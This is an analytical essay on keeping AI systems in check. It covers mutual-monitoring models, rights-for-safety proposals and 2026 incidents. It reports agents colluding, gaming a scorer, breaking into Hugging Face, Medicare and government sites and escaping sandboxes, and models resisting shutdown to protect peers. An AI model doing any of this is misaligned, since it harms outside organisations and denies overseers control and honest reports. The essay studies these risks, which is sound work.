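The tipping point is at 1 − 0.2/0.4, or half the population. It is lower if aligned systems leave people more, because they then grow more slowly. If they left people 0.3 instead of 0.2, misaligned systems would need only a quarter of the population to take over. In the model, the balance shifts gradually, but a company can update every copy of a popular AI system in a day, so a single faulty update could carry the population past the tipping point before anyone noticed.

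Mohseni also simulates what happens if misconduct gets harder to detect as AI improves. In his simulation, only highly aligned systems act as monitors. If all systems were monitors, they would catch 82 percent of misaligned systems at a capability of 1, but only 8 percent at a capability of 100. When the mix of systems stays fixed, people become worse off than they were before AI about 75 percent of the way along his simulated path of AI development. When misaligned systems can spread quickly, this happens 29 percent of the way along.

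One very well-aligned system would not be enough to protect people. A system that cares about people benefits when another system provides for them, so each would rather leave the giving to others. Systems that give also grow more slowly than those that don't. Mohseni shows that if even one system with resources falls short of the alignment required, the share people receive eventually falls to no more than what they need to live as well as they did before AI.

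These results depend on the assumption that systems spread by keeping resources. Today, companies decide which models to copy, and they mostly copy the ones customers want. Mohseni counts losing customers and being retired by a developer as penalties, so the expected penalty may now be fairly high. His warning would matter more if AI systems controlled their own money and compute. Nobody has measured *x*, *q* or *σ* for real systems.

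### What the agents did in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best evidence so far of how AI agents treat one another when nobody is supervising them closely. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers found when they spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack.

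OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started a message board on a system they all shared. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of those 700 were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

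The agents assigned each other work and set up rules for vetoing risky steps. Some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the rest. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

It is less clear what the other 500 or so agents did, but most had probably stopped running or arrived late. Few can have stayed out of the attack while it went on, because over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began joined in. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another continued but would not delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines. A third asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed this as manipulation. The agents sometimes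 restrained one another, but they did not stop the attack.

None of the agents told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and some raised the matter on the message board instead. If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance that all would stay silent would have been less than 0.1 percent. Either each agent's real chance was much lower or their choices were not independent. Both are plausible, because about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and copies can't be counted as independent witnesses.

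The incident was not a fair test of mutual checks. No agent was assigned to monitor the others, and none stood to gain by reporting them. Nearly all the rest were copies of a second OpenAI model, and one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The incident therefore doesn't show whether a rival company's system would have kept quiet if it had been rewarded for exposing misconduct. It does show that agents can start working together without anyone planning it, and that people can't count on them to report each other unprompted. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards.

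### Warnings that people did not use

OpenAI's staff had warnings before the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates unexpected communication between agents to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. They decided the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests and erased the board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently learned that its agents had broken into another company only when Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

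A better monitor alone would not have solved this problem. If people act on only half the reports, the expected penalty in Mohseni's first example falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and aligned systems lose their advantage. Overseers could avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance which alerts would stop a system automatically, though false alarms would then stop useful work.

The investigation also relied on a questionable monitor. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyze them. Its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no instance of the model lying but could not rule it out. The researchers thought a reasonable human would have avoided most of its mistakes,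 but they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) quotes an assessment that the difficulty of overseeing AI agents appears to be growing faster than AI's ability to help.

### Would one model protect another?

Monitors may also be less likely to report a system if they expect people to shut it down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another AI but never asked it to protect that AI. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company ordered Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down the other AI.

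All eight models sometimes protected the other AI instead of following their instructions. They deliberately put errors in their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply, or tried to copy the other model to safety. They did so more often when the other AI had been cooperative, but they sometimes protected uncooperative ones too. The highest rate was 99 percent. The researchers do not know why the models did this. According to Fortune (2026), they may be imitating loyalty learned from human writing, or they may be generally averse to harming other agents.

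The situations were invented and 99 percent was the most extreme result, so it is not a good estimate of how often a working monitor would lie. Refusing to delete another AI is also different from failing to report it. But the study weakens the hope that models from different makers would be naturally indifferent to what happens to one another.

It also suggests that harsh penalties could backfire. Suppose monitors reported only 20 percent of misaligned systems when the penalty was 0.8, but 50 percent when it was 0.5. The expected penalty would be 0.16 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so only the milder penalty would keep misaligned systems from spreading when *x* is 0.2. Instead of deleting a misbehaving system, overseers might restore an earlier version or restrict its access. They could also plant misconduct to see whether a monitor reported it, though a capable monitor might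 recognise the test.

### Different makers, narrow roles and human penalties

A defender of mutual checks could reply that better design would prevent collusion. Using systems from different makers would probably help. One training mistake would be less likely to affect every monitor, and a company would have a commercial reason to expose a rival's faults. METR observed that agents on the message board immediately understood messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because they were copies of the same model or similar ones. Unrelated systems might find secret cooperation harder. But different companies train on much of the same human writing, so their models may still behave alike. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the AI population they watch. A model from another company only partly meets that condition. Simple programs and human inspectors meet it more fully,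 but they may be unable to interpret what they monitor.

Systems with narrow roles would have less to offer one another. A monitor that checks one kind of payment and remembers nothing afterwards would gain little from colluding with other systems and could do little to help them. However, the agents in July also had narrow tasks and were supposed to be isolated, and they found each other through shared equipment. Narrow monitors can also miss misconduct spread across several jobs. Companies may be unwilling to keep agents apart. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that collaboration between agents was a trend in the industry, and his company's site hosts spaces where agents coordinate their work.

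If people controlled the penalties, AI systems could not simply agree to forgive one another. This safeguard seems strong when AI systems are about as capable as people. Far more capable systems might disable it, as they might disable an off switch. People would then need some of the AI systems to enforce the penalties.

Those systems might gain more by making a deal with their rivals. Russia, Prussia and Austria competed for influence in eastern Europe, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves. Siam, which lay between British and French colonies, lost considerable territory to both empires but stayed independent, partly because each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Rivalry between stronger powers can protect a weaker one, but only while they gain more from leaving it alone than from dividing it. People could be in a similar position among far more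 capable AI systems, unless some of those systems cared enough about people to refuse such a deal.

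## Legal rights and political standing for AI systems

Siam kept its independence partly because its stronger neighbours gained more by leaving it alone than by dividing it. The law might give AI systems a similar reason to leave people alone. A system that could earn money, own things and go to court would risk losing all of that if it overturned the legal order. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who applied theories of war to people and AGI, turn this idea into a detailed proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026).

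Salib and Goldstein want to make people safer by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who harms them or their property. They don't argue that AI systems are conscious or deserve rights. Companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights, but AI systems have none of them because the law treats them as the property of whoever made them.

The proposal applies to AI systems of "moderate power", which Goldstein also considers in his work on war. These systems have goals that conflict with people's and abilities that are roughly human, give or take a wide margin. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not restrain far stronger systems.

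### Why both sides attack

Suppose a company owns an AI system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent, and the company could use the same computers to run a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The company would want to delete or retrain the old system, and the law would let it. Either would stop the old system from pursuing its goals, so it would have a reason to resist. If it resisted by force, the police and the government would take the company's side, so the system would have a reason to disable them too. The company would get the benefit of the replacement, but everyone would share the risk of a fight.

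In Salib and Goldstein's first model, people and AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. For people, an attack can mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. For the AI, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Each side would try to make its victory permanent, because an opponent that recovered could strike back. The payoffs are as follows:

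| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for people in either case, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

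Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers, and only their order matters for this result. But a different order is quite possible. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that the winner kept only 2,500, neither side would want to attack an opponent it expected to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are plausible, and say they chose a prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. That difficulty makes it a good test for a remedy, but doesn't show that conflict would be the default.

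### Why punishment and a right to survive are not enough

Governments usually respond to dangerous behaviour by threatening to punish it. In this model, such threats do little more to deter AI systems. A system that owns nothing can't pay a fine, and one that already expects its owner to delete it loses nothing more if a court orders its deletion. Threats could still work on a system that expected to survive as long as it behaved. But its owner could not easily promise that, because a better replacement would give the owner a reason to delete even a well-behaved system.

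People could instead give AI systems a right not to be shut down, deleted or given new goals. Owners could still make them work almost entirely for human purposes. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under these terms gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so neither side attacks.

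This peace is fragile, because the right only moves value from people to the AI. Suppose a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have 3,999 to share with an AI that didn't resist. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so 3,999 would not be enough for both. Even with the original numbers, people would be safe only while they exploited the AI, because if they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

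The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Each protection places some burden on people, so they would be tempted to withdraw it when that burden became heavy. If the AI expected them to do so, the first model would apply again. An AI that was growing stronger would have even more reason for doubt, since people might want to strike while they still had the advantage.

### How repeated trade changes the payoffs

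Enforceable contracts solve a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If they trade, each ends up with 3. If no court will enforce the deal, either can get 5 by cheating the other, who is left with nothing. Both expect this, so they don't trade, and each is left with 1. When a court can make a cheater pay damages and costs, cheating brings only 2, so both keep their word.

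An AI system with contract rights could make similar deals. It might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. At present its customer could refuse to pay, and its owner could forbid the deal or take the proceeds. Contract rights would therefore be useless to the AI without property rights. It would also need the right to sue for damage, or customers could threaten to destroy it if it didn't accept their terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of the wealthy merchants it imprisoned. Foreign merchants couldn't recover what these prisoners owed them, and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

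No court could enforce a contract in which people and AI promised never to attack each other. If the AI broke it and won, there would be no working courts left, and perhaps nobody to bring the case. If people broke it and won, they would have destroyed the party that could sue. Courts could enforce a sale of computing time, because they would still exist after either side cheated.

One such trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but an attack ends all future trade. Salib and Goldstein calculate that 1,667 trades would bring each side 5,001, so two sides that expected to trade that often would do better to stay at peace. Unlike a right to survive, trade makes both sides richer, so people also gain from keeping their promise.

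The calculation leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. Suppose both sides value each year's gains at 0.9 times the previous year's. A steady yearly gain that lasted forever would then be worth ten times one year's gain. With 100 trades a year, each side would gain 300 a year, so all future trade would be worth 3,000, which is less than 5,000. Peace would be the better choice only if there were at least 167 trades a year, or if each trade were worth more.

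The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, even after years of trade, as if it lost all its earlier gains. A real attacker might keep them, and then only the prospect of future trade would restrain it. Salib and Goldstein do recognise that trade must have no known end date. If both sides knew when the last trade would be, each would want to attack just before it, and then even earlier to avoid being second.

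Even with enough trade, mutual attack remains possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. How confident each side must be that the other will stay peaceful depends on how much trade they expect. By Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, the figures are:

| Trades expected | Value of peace to each side | Minimum confidence that the other won't attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
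| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

At 1,667 trades, peace is possible, but the slightest suspicion would end it. Salib and Goldstein see law as a way to build trust. People would grant AI systems rights and respect them, which would show the systems that people meant to trade and not attack.

Evidence from human societies suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But these cases all involve groups of people with similar abilities, and neither group could copy itself or learn to do all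 of the other's work.

### When trade stops protecting people

Trade restrains an AI system only as long as the system expects to gain from it, and those gains shrink as less of its output depends on people. Peace could fail well before the gains ran out. Suppose trade brings each side 600 this year. If that continued forever, it would be worth 6,000 today, more than an attack. But if the gains fell by 10 percent a year, all future trade would be worth only about 3,160, which could be less than an attack. An AI that foresaw the decline would then have a reason to attack now.

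Salib and Goldstein reply that the gains might grow instead, because the more valuable an AI's own work becomes, the more it gains by leaving routine jobs to people. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It pays people to maintain its servers because any computing time it spent on repairs would be taken away from mathematics. Like Smith, they admit that this argument fails if the AI is short of energy. A powerful AI might end the shortage by building fusion plants, but it could just as well use the extra energy to run more machines that do people's jobs.

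People could also make war less attractive to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI seized power. In the example with falling gains, peace would again be the AI's better option if such a threat cut its prize from 5,000 to 3,000. Most ordinary computing doesn't need the most advanced chips, so people would lose less than the AI. The threat would work only if the AI could not disable the system first.

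Rights might also help AI systems grow too strong to restrain. Suppose AI systems owned 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent. They would own half of all wealth in about twenty years. They could buy weapons, political influence, or computing power to improve themselves. An AI that had been willing to trade might then no longer need to.

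Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, or to spend money on weapons or politics. It could also require them to record how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Punishment would have some force because the rights would give the systems money and a livelihood to lose. A court could fine an AI or bar it from certain business, much as a dishonest lawyer can lose his licence. Since a violation might not have hurt anyone yet, the fine would have to reflect how much it helped the AI gain power. The fine would also have to be larger if regulators missed many violations.

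Salib and Goldstein think rights would reduce the danger overall, because in their first model conflict is practically certain without them. Delay could only make an eventual war worse. This argument depends heavily on the first model. Suppose people would lose 50 percent of wars fought now and 90 percent of those fought after AI had grown rich. If war were certain without rights, and rights cut the risk to 40 percent, the chance of defeat would fall from 50 to 36 percent. But if the risk without rights were only 40 percent, and rights cut it to 30, the chance of defeat would rise from 20 to 27 percent.

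### When to grant rights, and whether to take them back

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI systems reach moderate power, and preferably much earlier, because probably nobody will know exactly when that point is near. An early grant would also be more convincing, because people would be giving up some control over systems they could still dominate. Salib and Goldstein suggest waiting only until AI systems can use the rights sensibly. Today's systems sometimes make foolish bargains, as children do, which is why most American states let children cancel their contracts.

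Legal rights granted early to AI systems might be hard to reverse once those systems were part of everyday business. Salib and Goldstein doubt this, because they think people would quickly unite to withdraw the rights if AI systems tried to seize power. That is probably true of a dramatic attack. But if people can easily withdraw the rights after a scare, an AI has less reason to rely on those rights, and the plan depends on that reliance. Making the rights harder to withdraw would give the AI more reason to rely on them, but it would also leave people less able to correct a mistake.

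Under the proposal, people would therefore give up part of their control in exchange for a better chance of peace. A company, for example, could no longer delete a system simply because it preferred another. A compromise law might preserve more control by letting a government pause any AI system at any time, provided that it stored the system intact, protected the system's property and paid for the lost time if the pause proved unjustified. A system that expected such treatment would have less reason to resist, though it would still have to trust the government to switch it back on.

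### Hanson's argument from shared law

Salib and Goldstein's plan depends on people having something to sell. The economist Robin Hanson offers a reason why law might protect people even if they had no useful skills left. His *Prefer Law To Values* argues that in the long run it matters more for people and robots to share an acceptable law than to agree on the right values. Foresight Institute's piece of the same title quotes his comparison with choosing a country to retire in, where a pensioner mainly wants the local workers to respect her property, since she doesn't expect to compete with them. If robots kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves, Hanson expects that people could live comfortably on what they owned, in a world that had become very rich.

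On this view, robots would leave human property alone because taking it would weaken the law that protected their own property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that people evolved to fear strangers but have since learned to live with them through trade, contracts, law and treaties. He argues that strangers need only be similar enough to use those methods.

Hanson's argument avoids the problem of shrinking gains from trade, but it relies on robots being unable to deny people the legal protections they keep for themselves. Human lawmakers have often made such exceptions. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and many prosperous farms. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. The federal government forced them to leave anyway, and in 1838 soldiers drove most of those who remained from their homes.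 Thousands died. American settlers still trusted the law to protect their own land, because it was clear that the exception didn't apply to them.

Pensioners are safer than the Cherokee were because they can vote and most workers expect to grow old, whereas AI systems would not expect to become human. People might be harder to single out if their property were thoroughly mixed with AI systems' property, for example if both owned shares in the same companies and held claims through the same banks. Seizing human property would then disrupt the AI systems' own affairs, at least until they had separated it from theirs.

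Some readers doubted that law could replace values. A comment on Hanson's post pointed out that if engineers could make robots value obeying the law, they could presumably give them other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Hanson that it makes little difference whether two selfish parties enjoy the same things. It adds that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. That seems right, but it doesn't help if engineers can't build such an AI. Law would then be useful as a backup, and it could also help people live with AI systems that others had built for other purposes.

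### Who would enforce the law

Both proposals need someone to enforce the rules against AI systems. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that neither side can credibly promise not to capture the courts, and their answer is to keep each dispute small. A court can make an AI pay for computing time as long as the police can seize its assets, which seems realistic while AI systems and people are roughly evenly matched. Enforcement would be harder if the AI kept its money on computers that only it controlled, or if judges relied on other AI systems to understand the case.

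A government could require AI systems to keep a large deposit with human-run banks, so that a court could collect a fine without the AI's cooperation. It could also ban them from owning the companies that supply courts and police with software. Such rules would make small violations expensive, but they would not stop a far stronger AI that decided to take over the banks, the courts and everything else at once. AI systems with property of their own might defend the courts against it, since they would have much to lose. People would then depend on those systems to defend human rights as well.

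### Citizenship, territory and the vote

In his work on war, Goldstein goes beyond private rights and suggests that AI systems could take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state that people create for them. He has also proposed giving them territory, which would make their position more like people's and so help both sides find limits to a war. Political rights might make their other rights more secure, because a legislature that grants them property rights could later tax their property away.

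Goldstein is more cautious in a joint article with Salib, where they make no firm recommendation on political rights. They observe that countries often protect the contracts and property of foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship, who can't vote, because countries profit from doing business with them. But they oppose giving AI systems a right to privacy or a right to improve themselves. They also oppose a right to reproduce, since an AI can copy itself in moments.

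Giving AI systems the vote is especially difficult because they can be copied. Suppose 40 million people vote in an election and the winner leads by 2 percentage points, or 800,000 votes. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, a system with a million copies could reverse the result, and one with slightly more than 40 million could outvote all the humans combined. Because making a new copy takes only computing power, while raising a new human voter takes about eighteen years, political parties would have a reason to buy chips instead of persuading people, and whoever owned the most chips could win.

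Giving each model one vote, however many copies it had, would keep copying from multiplying votes only if officials could say what counts as a different model. A company could train a thousand slightly different versions and claim a thousand votes. The City of London, the capital's old financial district, has faced a mild form of this problem in its local elections, where businesses can appoint voters. Larger firms get fewer votes per worker, so a firm with 1,000 workers appoints 29 voters, while the same workers divided among 1,000 one-person firms could have 1,000 votes. Dividing a firm this way is impractical because each new firm would need premises in the City, but AI copies would face no such obstacle unless the law created one.

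A country could instead reserve a fixed number of seats for AI systems. Making copies of themselves would then not help them in elections for the other seats, but a small bloc can have a lot of power. Suppose they held 10 seats in a parliament of 100, and two human parties held 46 and 44. Any two of the three groups could form a majority, so the AI bloc would have as much bargaining power as either party. A veto limited to laws about AI systems' own contracts and property would give them less power over everyone else, but it would let them block legal changes that people might need to regain control.

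AI systems wouldn't need votes to influence politics. Companies can't vote in American federal elections, but since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* they have been free to spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising. Rich AI systems could do the same unless the law forbade it, and they could write the advertisements themselves. The ban on political spending that Salib and Goldstein suggest would therefore matter even if AI systems never became citizens.

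A separate AI state would keep AI votes out of human elections. The idea has some appeal because democracies have rarely fought one another. But one common explanation for this is that voters don't want to die or lose their children in a war, and AI citizens with backup copies might not share that fear. If most of the copies came from one model, the state might also be a democracy in name only. People could sign treaties with it, but they would no longer govern the systems that lived there. If people and AI were about equally powerful, this might be better than a war. If AI were far stronger, people would have given it a territory and lost the legal authority to intervene.

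### Laws on AI personhood

Legislators have mostly moved against legal personhood for AI systems. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed one. Saudi Arabia announced the same year that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. This was largely a publicity event, and nobody explained what rights the robot had. In the United States, Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024.

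Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from legal personhood and from owning property, and make people responsible for harm caused by AI. It would also bar AI systems from marrying or serving as company directors or managers. Legislators in Missouri in 2025 and Oklahoma in 2026 also proposed banning AI personhood.

The rule about managers may matter more than the one about marriage. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company laws could already let software run a company that has no human members. The software could then sign contracts, own property and sue through the company without being a legal person itself. If a state bans AI personhood but leaves this route open, AI systems could hold wealth through companies without any of the duties that Salib and Goldstein would attach to it.

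## What governments and AI companies have done so far

Bills on AI personhood concern what AI systems may do one day, but in 2026 governments also had to respond to things AI agents had already done, such as entering other organisations' computers without permission. This was a fairly easy test of human control, because the agents were less capable overall than human organisations and the companies running them could still switch them off. Even so, people had to notice what the agents were doing, tell those affected, stop it and change the rules.

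### Three months to reach the prime minister

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

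| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

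More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI discovered the intrusion by reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. Nothing in the documents indicates that Services Australia noticed it independently. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's decision to send the report to a mailbox for tips from the public.

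The government also lost time, as nobody at Services Australia looked at the email for almost 36 hours. Staff rated the incident as low impact. On 19 September, a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute and was told it had not. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* describes.

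### Agents on American government websites

Two days later OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American federal websites. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that agents found developer keys at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet. If the incidents took place in July and August, the public learned of them between 25 and 86 days later.

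Outsiders found some of this activity independently. Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI, reported that agents had unsuccessfully attacked an Education Department website. The agents appeared to come from OpenAI, but the company had not confirmed this when it made its own disclosure. The Education Department said it had found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found uncontrolled activity on websites of the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and five states, but could not link all of it to one company.

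By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for searching its old records and reporting what it found. But an organisation that relies on such reports will learn of an intrusion only if the AI company looks for it, recognises it and decides to report it. Transluce's work suggests that independent monitoring can detect some of the intrusions that companies miss or don't disclose, at least while agents make little effort to hide.

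### What the companies stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's first shutdown was on 20 July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company turned off a computing service for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. The agents had already attacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services that OpenAI did not name.

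In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries things and receives a reward for success. The company kept its largest planned runs on hold until 28 August but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

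OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after its disclosure about the government websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, but the public did not learn of this until 23 October.

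The pauses were real, and the second exposed dangerous faults before they caused another incident, but OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

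At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. About seven weeks later, on 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as one of the two strongest models.

### Pausing while rivals continue

A short pause sets a company back only slightly. The industry has been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a company that paused would fall behind by roughly half a point in two weeks and seven points in six months. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's systems. Its two pauses show that a company will give up a few weeks of work after an embarrassing failure, but not that it would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

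In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards the company will have as its models improve. Anthropic said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer.

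If every company adopted the same condition, though, it would seldom lead to a long pause. Two companies that are level both lack a lead, so neither would stop. A company three months ahead could pause for two weeks and stay ahead, but not for six months. The condition would fail when the race was closest, which is also when each company would be under the most pressure to take less care over safety.

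OpenAI still has a broader promise in place. In a September post, it said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and cited the summer's pause as an example. OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it can rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's pauses in August came six months after it dropped its pledge, so a company's written policy may be a poor guide to whether it will pause.

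*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Competition does little to prevent this step, because it does not give rivals a lead. A company that slowed down alone would give rivals a lead, and neither man promised to do so. Competing companies that agree to slow down together may also need a government's permission, because competition law restricts such agreements.

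### Who can inspect, stop and punish

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under its AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model and appoint independent experts to help. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require a company to restrict a model in Europe, withdraw it or recall it.

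But the Act exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market. The agent in the Medicare portal was internal, so the Commission might have struggled to order a stop even if the agent had entered a European website. The Commission also has no authority over a training run in California unless the company wants to sell the result in Europe, although most large companies do.

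American states mostly require companies to describe their own precautions. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers. Illinois has gone further on inspection by requiring outside audits. Auditors can find what a company has overlooked or left out of its reports, but a finding stops a model only if the company acts on it or an official has the power to force the company to act.

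| Rules | Who inspects | Who can order a stop | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | The Commission, for the European market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Nobody routinely, since companies report on themselves | No regulator | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | A state office that relies largely on companies' filings | No regulator | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
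| White House accord | Auditors that the companies hire | Nobody outside the company | None |

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in that much about every ten minutes, so the penalty would hardly affect its decisions. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days of sales. The company would have to consider a penalty that large, though it might still accept it if it expected to lose more by falling behind competitors.

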